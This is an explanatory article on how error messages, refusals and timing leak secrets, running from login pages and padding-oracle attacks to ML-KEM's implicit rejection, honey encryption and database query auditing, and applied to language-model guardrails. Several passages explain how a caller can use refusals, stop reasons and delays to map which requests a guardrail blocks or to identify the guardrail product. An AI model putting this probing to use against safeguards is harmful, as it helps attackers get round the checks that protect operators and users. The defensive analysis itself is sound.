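# Preventing information leaks from error and refusal responses in black-box access to models

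## What a system reveals when it says no

Users of a web shop, a server that decrypts messages or a commercial language model have black-box access to it. They can send inputs and see outputs, but they cannot see the code, stored data, model weights or other internal state, which stay on the operator's machines. The outputs still depend on these hidden parts, even when the system fails or declines a request. An error message, a refusal, or the delay before either one can therefore reveal information that the operator meant to keep secret. Cryptographers and database theorists worked on this problem long before anyone had a language model to protect, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

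### The login page

A login page is the usual first example. *CWE-204*, an entry in the catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, gives the example of a login routine that checks the username first. If the account does not exist, the page displays "unknown username". If the account exists but the password is wrong, it displays "incorrect password". The separate messages help a customer who has mistyped her username, but they also let a stranger compile a list of real accounts without logging in, by trying different usernames with any password and noting which ones produce the second message. MITRE's fix is to show the same message for both failures, "incorrect username or password".

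People disagree about whether the list is worth protecting. In 2018 the publishing software WordPress used this same pair of messages. *Security problem*, a ticket in its public bug tracker by the pseudonymous d0rkpress (2018), called the result a "Login Oracle" and a failure of basic login security. The ticket also links to WordPress's handbook, which explains why the project does not count disclosed usernames as a security issue. That position is easy to understand for a blog that prints its authors' names under their posts, but on a clinic's patient portal, the existence of an account may itself be very sensitive.

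A single error message can still reveal which usernames exist if one kind of failure takes longer than another. The *Authentication Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a web security non-profit, describes a login routine with one generic error and a "quick exit". For an unknown username, the routine returns the error at once. For a known one, it first computes a hash of the password (a scrambled form, often slow to compute by design) and looks that up, so a stranger can tell the two cases apart by the delay. OWASP recommends computing the hash and doing the lookup whatever the username, so that both failures take approximately the same time. Programmers still make this mistake. *Observable Timing Discrepancy*, a page in GCVE's public vulnerability database, lists 401 timing vulnerabilities, including one from September 2024 in which response times revealed usernames on the Fides web server.

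OWASP warns that the difference can reappear in other places. Two failures may show the visitor the same page but return different HTTP status codes, the numbers that indicate to the browser how a request went. A login page that doesn't reveal which accounts exist gives little protection if the registration form replies "This user ID is already in use."

### Oracles, refusals and side channels

The WordPress ticket used the standard word, "oracle", for anything an attacker can query repeatedly and get a reliable answer from, even if the answer is only one bit. In an error oracle, the answers are a system's error or refusal responses, from which the attacker learns whether an attempt failed and sometimes why. Developers can create one by accident. The classic case in cryptography is the padding oracle, a server whose errors reveal whether a decrypted message had the right format.

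With language models, a refusal is a response that openly declines a request. It may come from the model or from a guardrail, a component that checks the model's inputs, outputs or tool calls (its requests to run other software) and blocks some of them. A side channel carries information through how a response arrives, such as its timing or size, rather than through its content. The delay in OWASP's quick-exit routine is therefore a side channel, while the two messages in MITRE's routine are not, because they differ in content.

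MITRE files all of this under one parent entry, CWE-203, "Observable Discrepancy". In version 4.20 of the catalogue (April 2026), as reproduced in GCVE's *Observable Discrepancy*, the entry applies to a product that "behaves differently or sends different responses under different circumstances" in a way that an unauthorized actor can observe. In version 4.16, MITRE's *CWE-203* also required the difference to expose "security-relevant information about the state of the product", such as whether an operation had succeeded. Two narrower entries cover the login page. CWE-204, "Observable Response Discrepancy", concerns "different responses to incoming requests" from which outsiders can learn about internal state that the operator did not mean them to see. MITRE's *CWE-208*, "Observable Timing Discrepancy", concerns two operations that "require different amounts of time to complete", where an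 observer can learn something relevant to security from the difference.

Taken literally, the current wording of CWE-203 covers every working login page, since a login page has to behave differently when the password is right. An operator therefore can't remove every discrepancy, but can decide which ones outsiders see and try to limit what they learn from them.

A caller of a language model often has more to look at than a visitor to a login page. Through a typical programming interface he may see:

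- the text of the reply, including the wording of any refusal
- a status code, which may differ between an ordinary reply and a blocked one
- a stop reason, a field that records why the output ended (the model finished, it reached a length limit, a filter cut it off)
- a token count, a token being the unit of text, a word or part of one, that the model produces one at a time
- token probabilities, meaning how likely the model rated the tokens it produced and some of the alternatives
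- the delay before the first token and between later ones

Not every provider returns every field. But if an operator gives all refusals the same text and leaves different stop reasons in the responses, the stop reasons can still leak information, as the status codes did on the login page.

### What a failure can be informative about

Sometimes a failure reveals a stored secret, such as a username or a record in a database the model can search. One case MITRE lists under CWE-204 is a version control system (software that keeps the history of a set of files) whose error messages differed depending on whether a file existed.

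A failure can also show a caller which requests a guardrail allows and which it blocks, even if there is no stored data to steal. Network filters had the same problem earlier. MITRE's list includes a product that let outsiders work out which ports (a machine's numbered entry points on a network) it was filtering, because a counter in its reply packets had a different value for those ports.

A refusal can also reveal which components the operator has installed. MITRE's *CWE-205*, in its October 2026 wording, covers behaviour that reveals a product's "internal state or decision process" or "differences from other products with equivalent functionality". In one of its examples, a product altered network error messages so unusually that anyone who received one could tell the product was in use. A guardrail has the same weakness if it returns distinctive text or a distinctive code when it blocks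 something. An attacker who can identify the guardrail may be able to get a copy and study it without the operator watching.

### Counting the bits

Information theory puts a ceiling on what replies can leak. The unit is the bit, the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015), a thesis on measuring leaks in programs, proves that a program's output cannot reveal more about a secret input than the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. Suppose, then, that a caller can distinguish k outcomes each time he sends a query. After n queries he has seen one of at most kⁿ sequences of replies, so he has learned at most

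log₂(kⁿ) = n × log₂(k) bits.

If a system answers only yes or no, each query yields at most one bit. Twenty queries yield at most twenty bits, which is enough to identify one of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possibilities.

The number k counts every outcome the caller can tell apart, not just the messages. MITRE's login routine has three outcomes (success and two kinds of failure), or about 1.58 bits per attempt. The generic message reduces this to two outcomes, or one bit, but a noticeably slow case brings the count back to three. An interface with three wordings, two status codes and four recognisably different delays could have as many as 24 outcomes, or 4.6 bits per query.

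The operator can also use the formula to reduce leaks, by lowering k or n. Returning the same response for every kind of failure lowers k, and limiting the number of attempts lowers n. OWASP recommends such a generic message but admits that it may confuse legitimate users, some of whom will give up after several tries. For sites that cannot accept this, OWASP suggests a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to slow down automated callers, and notes that protection against brute-force guessing also keeps a stranger from listing accounts at scale. Both measures leave k unchanged but make a large n harder to reach.

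A program can leak far less than the ceiling. As the thesis shows, it reaches the ceiling only if the secret fully determines the output and every output is equally likely. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a random 64-bit password. A single guess has two possible outcomes, so the ceiling is one bit, but the reply is almost certain to be "wrong", so the guess yields only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits. The same check would yield the full bit if both outcomes were equally likely. Listing accounts is so much easier than guessing passwords because a common name may well have an account, so the reply is hard to predict and the stranger learns a lot from it.

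Counting leaked bits works best for measuring the risk to a stored secret. It measures the danger less well when an attacker is probing the boundary between what a guardrail allows and blocks. Describing that boundary in full might take an enormous number of bits, but the attacker needs only one request that passes and still gets him what he wants. Identifying the installed components takes very few bits. If there were twenty guardrail products on the market, five well-chosen yes/no answers could tell them apart, and a distinctive rejection message could do it in a single query.

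### Adaptive queries and unreliable answers

An attacker who reads each reply before writing the next query can do much better than one who sends a fixed list. Köpf and Basin modeled these adaptive attacks, giving the attacker's remaining uncertainty about a secret as a function of the number of queries. *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* (Bultan, 2021) teaches students a version in which each query divides the possible secrets into groups and the reply shows which group contains the true one.

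In one of Bultan's examples, the secret is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the system answers only three questions: whether the secret is 1, whether it is at most 2, and whether it is at most 3. An attacker who must choose the questions in advance needs all three, because any two would fail to distinguish some pair of numbers. An attacker who can wait for each reply needs only two, starting with whether the secret is at most 2. The gap grows quickly with the number of possible secrets. For a secret between 1 and 1,048,576, with questions of the same form, the adaptive attacker needs 20 questions, while an attacker who chooses them in advance needs 1,048,575.

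*Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (2015) proves that the maximum leakage is the same whether or not an attacker adapts his queries to earlier replies. If the system always gives the same reply to the same query, he can reach that maximum by asking every possible query once, in any order. Adapting reduces the number of queries he needs, and an operator can limit how many he makes.

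An attacker gains the most when the system reveals that a guess is partly right. MITRE describes a password check that compares one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with a correct first character takes slightly longer to fail. The attacker can then keep that character and work on the next. There are about 6.6 quadrillion possible eight-character passwords using the 95 printable characters on an ordinary keyboard, but an attacker who can confirm the characters one by one needs at most 760 guesses. (MITRE's estimate is "a few hundred guesses".) In practice, he would have to repeat many guesses because network delays make the timing differences harder to detect.

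That kind of blur protects less than it might seem to, because an oracle can be wrong some of the time and still be useful. Suppose a yes/no reply is wrong at random in 10% of cases. If the attacker asks the same question five times and takes the majority answer, he is wrong less than 1% of the time. Each reply still carries up to 0.53 bits, so he needs at least about 38 queries to get twenty bits, compared with 20 queries to a perfect oracle. At an error rate of 40%, he needs nearly 700. He learns nothing only at 50%, where the reply is a coin toss. This assumes the errors are independent. If the same query always brings the same wrong answer, repeating it is useless, and he has to rephrase the question or check the answer some other way. Systems that return decoys, which are harmless outputs made to look like the result he wanted, aim to put him in roughly that position.

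### The caller and the eavesdropper

The attacker in these examples is the caller, who writes the queries and reads every response. An eavesdropper can only watch someone else's traffic, perhaps from the same wireless network or from inside an internet provider. Encryption hides the words from him, but usually not the amount or timing of the data.

The simplest case in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) is close to that of someone observing traffic. The attacker is "purely passive", in that someone else picks the input and he receives an output that depends on it. The ceiling on the leak also holds for the traffic observer, except that k is now the number of traffic patterns he can tell apart.

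The two adversaries also threaten different people. A caller usually wants something that belongs to the operator, or to others whose data the operator holds. An eavesdropper wants to know what the user asked the model or whether it refused. A defence against the caller may therefore do nothing about the eavesdropper. For example, using the same short text for every refusal doesn't stop an eavesdropper who can't read the replies. It may even help him, because an encrypted reply of about that size is then a fair sign that the model refused.

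## Error oracles in cryptography and the random key returned in place of an error

Vaudenay showed in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002) that a padding oracle can let an outsider read encrypted messages without learning the key. Protocol designers tried making all the errors look the same, but this was not enough. Some newer systems return no error and continue with a random key.

### Reading a message one byte at a time

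Many encryption methods work on blocks of fixed size, such as 16 bytes for the widely used AES cipher. A message rarely fills its last block exactly, so the sender adds padding. Under the rule Vaudenay studied, a sender who is n bytes short adds n bytes, each with the value n. A padded message therefore ends in 1, or 2 2, or 3 3 3, and so on. The receiver decrypts the message and checks that it ends this way, then removes the padding if it does or treats the ending as an error if it doesn't.

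In cipher block chaining (CBC), the sender also XORs each block with the previous encrypted block. XOR flips the bits of one string wherever the other has a 1, so doing it twice with the same string restores the original. To decrypt, the receiver runs the cipher backwards on an encrypted block, which gives an intermediate block, and XORs that with the previous encrypted block to get the text. An eavesdropper has the encrypted blocks, because they travel in the open, and lacks only the intermediate block, since computing it requires the key.

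The server has the key, so the attacker makes it do the computation. He sends a block of his own followed by the block he wants to read. The server computes the intermediate block, XORs it with the attacker's block and checks the padding of the result. The attacker never sees the result, only whether the padding was valid.

1. He tries different values for the last byte of his own block. One of the 256 values turns the last byte of the result into 1, which is valid padding, so the server accepts it. It rejects nearly all the others.
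2. He now knows that the last intermediate byte, XORed with the value he sent, gives 1, so he can work out that byte. XORing it with the last byte of the original preceding block gives him the last byte of the text.
3. He adjusts his last byte so that the result ends in 2, then tries values for the byte before it until the server accepts 2 2. He continues with 3 3 3 and works his way to the front of the block.

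Occasionally the server accepts a value in the first step because the result happens to end in 2 2 or some longer padding, and a few extra queries show which. The attacker finds each byte after about 128 tries on average, half of 256, so a 16-byte block takes about 2,048 queries. Guessing the whole block at once would mean choosing among 2¹²⁸ possibilities. The attack needs far fewer guesses because it confirms each byte separately, as with the password check that stops at the first wrong character. A block holds at most 128 bits, so each reply reveals at most about a sixteenth of a bit on average, well below the one-bit limit for a yes/no answer, but together the replies are enough to recover the block.

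Daniel Bleichenbacher, then at Bell Laboratories, had used the same kind of feedback in 1998 against RSA, a public-key method that browsers used to send session keys to web servers. The format then required a decrypted message to begin with two fixed bytes, and some servers revealed whether it did. An attacker could submit altered versions of a recorded ciphertext, each of which multiplied the hidden message by a known number. Only about one number in 65,536 begins with the right two bytes, so every acceptance narrowed the range in which the hidden message could lie. The method became known as the "million message attack" because it took roughly that many queries. Variants still worked against many servers in 2018, and researchers reported more in 2023.

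### Identical errors and unequal delays

The obvious repair is to return a single error for every failure, as OWASP recommends for login pages. Servers using SSL 3.0, the predecessor of the TLS protocol that protects web traffic, already returned the same error for bad padding and for a bad message authentication code (MAC), a tag computed with a secret key that lets the receiver detect tampering. TLS 1.0 had separate errors for the two. Vaudenay thought it "debatable" whether a client could still tell the failures apart in SSL 3.0.

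The standard for IPsec, a protocol for encrypting internet traffic between machines, had the receiver discard an invalid message without replying and log the event. Vaudenay considered it reasonable to assume that an attacker could still get the same one bit of information from the receiver's inactivity.

A padding error in TLS also ended the session, so each session allowed only one wrong guess. Vaudenay called this a "bomb oracle". The attacker has only a 1 in 256 chance of reading the last byte of a block, and a 1 in 65,536 chance of reading the last two. Ending the session gives less protection when the same secret is sent in many sessions, as an email password is each time the email program logs in.

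Vaudenay proposed changing the order of the checks. The sender pads the message first, then authenticates and encrypts the whole padded message, and the receiver checks the padding only after confirming that the message is authentic. An attacker who cannot forge the authentication never reaches the padding check. His messages are always rejected, and he learns nothing from the rejections because he can predict them. Vaudenay at first thought full authentication was excessive, but he changed his mind when the cryptographer David Wagner found an attack on a simpler version that used a plain hash instead.

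TLS kept the old order in its CBC mode, with padding outside the MAC. *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013), a post on cryptographic engineer Adam Langley's blog ImperialViolet, points out that an attacker therefore only has to detect that the padding check succeeded, even if the authentication check then fails. As on the login page, unequal delays can reveal this even when the error messages are identical.

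People knew about that weakness by February 2003, when the OpenSSL project, whose software many web servers use for encryption, issued an advisory on timing attacks against CBC encryption in SSL and TLS. Ramzan (2003) wrote in a mailing-list discussion of it, *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, that handling errors and timing replies carefully should reduce the risk. The TLS 1.1 and 1.2 standards took this approach. Packt's textbook chapter *Lucky 13* explains that they had the receiver verify the MAC even after finding malformed padding, so that a bad message would not fail noticeably sooner.

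A small timing difference remained. To verify the MAC, the receiver needs the padding to determine where the message ends. When bad padding made this impossible, implementations typically treated the whole record as message, and computing a MAC over a longer message can take slightly longer. In *Lucky Thirteen* (2013), AlFardan and Paterson measured this difference and used it to recover plaintext. They did not consider the attacks in that form a significant danger to ordinary users, but they expected the attacks to improve. The leak was hard to fix correctly, and in 2016 OpenSSL disclosed that its own fix for Lucky Thirteen had introduced another padding oracle.

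### Continuing with a random key

A server that has to report failures handles them on a separate path, and any difference in how that path behaves can leak information. The designers of TLS recognized this when they responded to Bleichenbacher's attack. Their fix, which cryptographers call implicit rejection, required the server to substitute a random value and continue if the decrypted RSA message had the wrong format. The handshake (the exchange that sets up a session) would still fail, but only at a later step, where a badly formatted message looked the same as a well-formatted one whose content the attacker didn't know.

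The most prominent current example is ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key and should withstand attacks by quantum computers. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024) specifies it for US federal use. Alice creates a public encapsulation key and a private decapsulation key. Bob uses the public key to produce a shared secret and a ciphertext, and sends her the ciphertext. Alice decapsulates it with her private key and should get the same 256-bit secret, which they can then use to encrypt their conversation.

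Suppose Alice's software simply decrypted every ciphertext it received. An attacker could build a ciphertext himself, so that he knew the secret inside, and then alter it slightly. Depending on Alice's private key, decryption would either still recover the original content or produce something else. The session would work if she recovered the original, because her shared secret would match his, and fail otherwise. Each attempt would give him one bit of information about her private key, and enough of these bits would reveal the whole key.

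ML-KEM prevents this by having Alice redo Bob's encryption. Encryption needs random numbers, and Bob derives his by hashing the message he encrypts, so anyone who recovers the message can reproduce his ciphertext exactly. Decapsulation runs in this order:

1. Decrypt the ciphertext c to get a message.
2. Hash the message together with a hash of the public key. This gives a candidate secret and the random numbers Bob should have used.
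3. Compute a fallback secret by hashing c with z, a random 32-byte value stored in the private key for this purpose.
4. Encrypt the message again with the derived random numbers and compare the result with c.
5. If the two differ, replace the candidate with the fallback secret. Return whichever is left.

An altered ciphertext fails the comparison even when it still decrypts to the original message, so the attacker gets the fallback key whether or not the alteration changed the decrypted message. That key depends only on z and c, not on what the decryption produced. The attacker may later notice that the session doesn't work, but he already knew it wouldn't when he altered the ciphertext.

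The caller always receives 256 bits. NIST requires the software to destroy the result of the comparison before finishing and forbids returning it "in any form". The software still returns an explicit error for inputs that fail a basic check, such as a ciphertext of the wrong length. These errors are harmless because the sender can check the length without the software's help.

Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025) explain in *KyberSlash* that an attacker who does not know z cannot distinguish the fake secret from a valid one, and that he gets the same fake secret if he sends the same ciphertext again. (Kyber is the design from which NIST derived ML-KEM.) A genuine ciphertext also gives the same secret every time, so if Alice's software drew a fresh random value at each rejection, the attacker could send a ciphertext twice and recognize the rejection from the mismatch.

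NIST's (2024) slides on the comments it received list a request to switch to explicit rejection. A reasonable argument for the switch is that the re-encryption check already makes the failure of an altered ciphertext predictable. The advantage of implicit rejection is that the surrounding software has no error to log or pass on, but this also makes problems harder for programmers to diagnose. Replying to Moody (2024) in the NIST public forum thread *Updates for FIPS 203*, the engineer Simon Hoerder predicted that implicit rejection would cause "head scratching" among developers who have to build ML-KEM into a system. According to a comment in the source code of *ML-KEM*, a JavaScript implementation, decapsulation "never throws an error" even if the sender used the wrong public key. It returns a different secret, so developers have to work out why nothing decrypts.

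Honest users almost never receive the random fallback key. NIST estimates that an untampered exchange produces mismatched secrets with probability 2⁻¹³⁸·⁸ in the smallest version of ML-KEM, and with lower probability in the others.

### Implementations that still leak

Implicit rejection makes the official outputs uninformative, but the computer still carries out the decryption and the comparison, which can leak information in other ways, such as through their running time. Bernstein and colleagues found two timing leaks in the November 2023 version of Kyber's reference code. The code avoided the usual mistakes, such as branches that depend on secret data, but it divided numbers that depended on secret data by a constant, 3329. Compilers often replace such a division with a multiplication, but under some common settings, such as optimizing for code size, they emit a division instruction.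 On many processors, that instruction's running time depends on the number being divided, so it can reveal information about the secret data.

One of the two leaks was in the re-encryption step. When Alice re-encrypts, the timing of the same division reveals whether decryption recovered the message the attacker expected, which is the bit that the fallback hides. The division is harmless when Bob encrypts, because his ciphertext is public anyway. On a small Cortex-M4 processor, an attack using the re-encryption leak recovered the private key in all ten trials, after 24,576 decapsulations and within four minutes. On a Raspberry Pi 2, an attack using the other leak, in the decryption step, took two to four hours and about 1.8 million decapsulations, and also succeeded in all ten trials. On a third processor, the Cortex-A55, the re-encryption attack needed almost 37 million decapsulations in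 the single trial reported. The maintainers of various affected libraries quickly patched the leaks.

A leak that needs physical access to the device has been harder to prevent. In *Exploring Side-Channel Protections in Hardware Implementations of PQC ML-KEM Verification*, Ranney, Makaram and colleagues (2026) measured the power a device draws while comparing the submitted ciphertext with the re-encrypted one. If the attacker's change did not alter the decrypted message, the two ciphertexts differ in very few bits. Otherwise about half the bits differ, and the circuit draws more power. Each measurement that distinguishes the two cases gives an inequality about the private key. An existing solver needs 6,000 of these inequalities to recover a key if all the classifications are right, and at most 8,000 even if 10% are wrong.

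On an unprotected microcontroller, the team classified 94.8% of cases correctly. They also tested configurable chips (FPGAs), which can compare many bits at once. Wider comparisons were faster but leaked more. Accuracy was only 62.9% at 32 bits, too low to recover the key, but rose to 99.1% at 128 bits and 100% at 512. The team also tested masking, a defence that splits secret values into random shares, and report that their masked FPGA designs still leaked enough for full key recovery. The laboratory set-up favoured the attacker, because the devices ran only the function under study, without electrical noise from other work. An attacker would also need to be able to send unlimited ciphertexts to a device that kept using the same key.

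Neither attack told fake secrets from real ones by looking at them. Both went around the fallback and observed the computation that chose it.

### Wrong passwords that open onto plausible messages

ML-KEM's fallback handles a fairly easy case, since the attacker already knows that his altered ciphertext will fail. *Honey Encryption* (Juels and Ristenpart, 2014) addresses a harder case, in which the attacker does not know whether his attempt succeeded and the decoy has to keep him from finding out.

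Juels and Ristenpart consider an attacker who has stolen a file encrypted with a password and tries likely passwords on his own computer, where the owner cannot limit the number of guesses. A wrong password usually produces gibberish and the right one produces a readable message, so the file itself serves as an error oracle. Their slides describe the standard precaution of hashing the password repeatedly, commonly 10,000 times, before using it as a key. This slows each guess, but the attacker still recognizes the right password when he reaches it.

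In honey encryption, decrypting with a wrong password produces a plausible but false message. The central component, a distribution-transforming encoder, converts messages into random-looking numbers called seeds and back again. It gives each message a share of the seeds in proportion to the message's probability. Suppose there are four seeds and three messages, A with a probability of one half and B and C with one quarter each. A gets two of the seeds, and B and C get one each. To store A, the software picks one of A's two seeds at random and encrypts it with the password. Decrypting with a wrong password yields each of the four seeds with equal probability, so an attacker gets A half the time and B or C a quarter of the time each, as if he had drawn a message from the real distribution. He therefore can't tell whether a password he tries is the right one.

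All this depends on knowing how likely each message is. Juels and Ristenpart built working schemes for credit card numbers and RSA private keys, both of which follow strict rules. Their slides also mention English text among the things people encrypt with passwords, which is much harder to model. Even with card numbers, a modelling error can help an attacker. The last digit of a card number is a check digit computed from the others, so only one in ten random strings of digits is valid. If the encoder ignored this rule, an attacker with a million candidate passwords could discard about 900,000 of them. If he also knew the victim's bank, which the first digits identify, he could discard most of the rest, unless the encoder drew all its decoys from that bank. The encoder therefore has to match the probabilities that someone with the attacker's knowledge of the victim would assign.

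In the example, even a flawed model leaves the attacker with 100,000 candidates, where ordinary encryption would have left him with one. Venafi's *Honey Encryption and Machine Identities* quotes Juels as saying that the model "doesn't have to be perfect to be good".

Even a perfect encoder may not protect a message if the attacker has outside information. *Honey Encryption Beyond Message Recovery Security*, a follow-up that strengthens the original scheme in other respects, proves that an attacker with unlimited computing power can always recover the message if he has a few encryptions of messages he already knows. For example, if the owner used one password for several files, the attacker can try each candidate password on a file whose contents he knows. Only the right password, barring a rare coincidence, will reproduce those contents.

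### Two conditions for a perfect decoy

ML-KEM and honey encryption rely on the same two conditions. First, given everything the attacker knows, decoys must have the same distribution as real outputs, including when the attacker repeats a query. Second, the attacker must be unable to check an output without a known example or help from someone who holds the secret.

A random key meets the first condition because real keys look like uniformly random bits to anyone without the secret, and a computer can produce such bits easily. It meets the second because a key has no meaning of its own. A key is correct only if it matches the key somebody else has, and a string of 256 bits doesn't show whether it does.

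Free text can sometimes come close. Suppose a hospital's language model refuses to reveal a patient's blood group, and the operator considers returning a false one instead. The frequencies of blood groups are public, and a stranger can't check the answer without access to the patient or her records. A decoy drawn from those frequencies could satisfy both conditions if the system gives the same answer each time and doesn't contradict it elsewhere. It would fail against a caller who already knows a few patients' blood groups and asks about them first. Honey encryption has the same weakness when an attacker already knows some of the messages.

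A fake key can be worthless and still look exactly like a good one, but the value of instructions, explanations and program code lies in the text itself. Fake instructions are harmless only if they omit or falsify something that real ones would contain, so the two distributions have to differ. Making the fake fluent is no longer much of an obstacle, since language models capture plausible text far better than anything available for English in 2014. But an attacker can check more than the style by running the code, looking up the facts or trying the procedure.

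How far the second condition holds then depends on how much time and money those checks take. Running a short program takes seconds, while testing a long physical procedure may take weeks and require expensive materials. A text decoy can make checking slow or expensive, but unlike the fallback key, it cannot make checking impossible for someone with enough knowledge and time.

Repeated questions are also harder to handle in text than in ML-KEM. ML-KEM needs to repeat its answer only for an identical ciphertext, because any two different ciphertexts give unrelated secrets. In text, two differently worded questions about the same fact should get the same answer, and a caller can compare the answers to as many wordings as he likes. A decoy system for text would therefore have to detect which questions are about the same fact and keep its false answers to them consistent.

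Finally, a guardrail's decoy must conceal more than ML-KEM's. Everyone knows that ML-KEM rejects ciphertexts that weren't produced by following its encapsulation procedure. Someone probing a guardrail wants to learn which requests it blocks, so a decoy they recognize leaks the same bit as an open refusal.

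## When a refusal discloses the secret it protects

An attacker needs thousands of queries to recover a message from a padding oracle, but a single refusal from a database may reveal the exact value that the operator wanted to protect. Database theorists traced this leak to the rule that decides when to refuse. They found that under a safe rule, the database must also refuse some harmless questions or else give false answers. Language models that keep secrets by refusing have the same problem, and some also quote the secret in the refusal.

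### A refusal that reveals a number

Some databases hold confidential figures, such as salaries, and answer only questions about groups of people. A program called an auditor checks each new question against the answers already given, and refuses if the new answer would let the asker work out an individual's figure.

Suppose the database holds three confidential numbers, a, b and c, and a user has learned from an earlier query that the largest is 10. The user now asks for the larger of a and b.

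- If a or b is 10, the answer is 10. The asker learns that one of these two numbers is 10 but not which one, and c could be anything up to 10. The auditor lets the answer through.
- If a and b are both below 10, any answer, say 8, would show that c is 10, since one of the three has to be. The auditor refuses.

The auditor therefore refuses only when c is 10, so an asker who knows the rule can work out c from the refusal. She doesn't get the 8, but she learns the number the auditor was trying to protect. *Simulatability* (2012), a set of university lecture slides, works through the same attack with five numbers and attributes it to a privacy analysis that "did not assume that attacker knows the algorithm".

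A refusal can also expose several values at once. Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing* give an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim in which three numbers add up to 15 and the auditor refuses to reveal the largest. If the largest were above 5, many combinations would fit and the auditor could safely answer, so the refusal reveals that all three numbers are 5.

In Nissim's other example, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone determine any of them to within one unit. It refuses to give the sum of d₁ and d₂, which reveals that both are at most 1 or both are at least 99. It then answers that d₂ and d₃ add up to 50. This means d₂ can't be 99 or more, so d₁ and d₂ lie between 0 and 1, and d₃ lies between 49 and 50. The auditor checked the second sum only against earlier answers, of which there were none, and did not account for what the asker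 had learned from its refusal.

### Refusing without looking at the data

In all these examples, the decision to refuse depended on numbers that the asker could not see. In *Simulatable auditing*, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed removing that dependence. An auditor is simulatable if another program, the simulator, can reproduce its decisions from the earlier questions and answers and the new question, without access to the database. The asker has the same information, so she could run the simulator herself and predict every refusal. She therefore learns nothing new from a refusal. Vaudenay's repair for padding oracles worked for the same reason.

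In the example with a, b and c, a simulatable auditor starts from the asker's knowledge that the largest number is 10. It then checks whether the new answer would be revealing for any three numbers that fit this fact. It would be for 3, 8 and 10, so the auditor refuses. It refuses even if a is 10 and the answer would have been harmless, so the refusal tells the asker nothing about c.

A simulatable auditor makes many refusals that the actual data don't require. If a, b and c come from the same distribution and ties are rare, c is the largest about one time in three. The original auditor refuses only then, while the simulatable one always refuses. With a hundred numbers and a question that leaves out one of them, the original auditor would refuse one time in a hundred and the simulatable one every time. Nissim's sum example is more extreme. Three numbers are hardly ever all equal, but whatever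 their sum is, they could be, so a simulatable auditor that has given out the sum can never give out the largest.

Suppose each record says only whether a person has a certain disease, and someone asks how many people in a group have it. Shmatikov points out that such a count could always be revealing, because everybody in the group may have the disease. An auditor that must rule out every possible exposure without looking at the data therefore has to refuse even the first question.

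An operator who can tolerate a small leak can answer more often. With a, b and c, the auditor could refuse whenever c is the largest and also in half of the other cases, chosen at random. A refusal would then raise the asker's estimate of the chance that c is 10 from one third to one half, and she would get an answer in a third of cases. The auditor would have to remember each random choice, or the asker could repeat the question until she got an answer. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, a 2014 paper, proposes instead that the auditor work out what each refusal discloses and take it into account when deciding whether to answer later questions. In the example with the sum of 50, such an auditor would have withheld the sum.

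### Lying, refusing and doing both

Auditors of this kind deal with sums, maxima and other statistics, while controlled query evaluation deals with yes/no questions and everything that follows logically from the answers. Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet began this work in 1983 by studying how a refusal can give away a secret. They proved that one of their rules for refusing was safe even if the asker knew which information was secret. Joachim Biskup and Piero Bonatti later compared refusing with lying.

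In this framework, a component called the censor keeps a log of what the asker already knows, adds each answer to it, and checks what the asker could infer from the next one. Biskup and Weibert, in a paper on refusal, assume that the asker knows both the list of secrets and the censor's algorithm. Their example of a secret is that a person, X, has AIDS. The asker must always consider it possible that X does not. The asker may learn that X is healthy, because the censor protects only the fact that he has AIDS.

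The censor has to consider both possible answers and refuse if either would reveal a secret. If it refused only when the true answer was revealing, refusing to say whether X has AIDS would disclose that he does. Under the stricter rule, the decision depends on the question and the log but not on the truth, as in simulatable auditing. The drawback is also the same, because the asker gets a refusal even if X is healthy.

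A censor can also lie, answering "no" to the question about AIDS whatever the truth is. The asker never sees a refusal, but the lies have to be consistent with everything else she knows, and the censor can run out of lies that are. Suppose there are two secrets, that X has HIV and that X has hepatitis, and everybody knows that a certain clinic treats only people with at least one of these infections. The asker first asks whether X is a patient there. He is, and "yes" reveals neither secret on its own, so a censor that checks the secrets one at a time tells the truth. If she then asks whether he has HIV, the censor has no safe answer, because "yes" would reveal that secret and "no" would imply that he has hepatitis.

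To avoid this, a lying censor must protect each secret and also their disjunction, which is the statement that at least one of them is true. In the example, it has to lie earlier and deny that X is a patient at the clinic. A censor that follows this rule never gets stuck. If "yes" and "no" would both establish the disjunction, the log would already imply it, because one of the two answers has to be true. But the censor now has to lie about facts that are harmless in themselves, and it has to lie about more of them as the list of secrets grows.

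Lying doesn't work if the database must protect both sides of a question, for instance that X belongs to a certain political party and also that he does not. Any "yes" or "no" that the asker believes leads her to believe one of the two statements the database must protect. If the database always reversed the truth, an asker who knew this could recover the truth by reversing each answer.

Biskup and Bonatti combined lying and refusal. Their censor tells the truth if the truth is harmless, lies if the truth would reveal a secret but the opposite answer would not, and refuses if both answers would reveal one. It needs to protect only the individual secrets, because it can refuse when a censor that only lies would have no safe answer. The refusal reveals nothing because it depends on both possible answers, not on which is true.

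The replies about an X who has HIV and attends the clinic would be as follows:

| Method | "Is X a patient at the clinic?", asked first | "Does X have HIV?", asked after that | "Does X have HIV?", asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | yes (true) | refusal | refusal |
| Lying | no (false) | no (false) | no (false) |
| Doing both | yes (true) | refusal | no (false) |

Biskup and Bonatti showed that the combined method can be more cooperative than either method alone. It is more truthful than lying about the clinic, and if X did not have HIV, it would correctly answer "no" where the refusing censor would still refuse. But that correct answer benefits only an asker who believes the database's answers. An asker who knows the rules expects to hear "no" whether or not X has HIV, so she learns nothing from it. The asker who believes the answers is also the one the lies deceive, which raises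 a separate ethical question.

Biskup also found that, if the asker does not know what is on the list of secrets, a system that refuses can give more useful answers than one that lies, while protecting the same secrets. An operator can't rely on this for long if outsiders can easily guess the list or reconstruct it from the refusals. *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2005) extends all three methods to databases that do not always contain the answer.

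### Neither confirm nor deny

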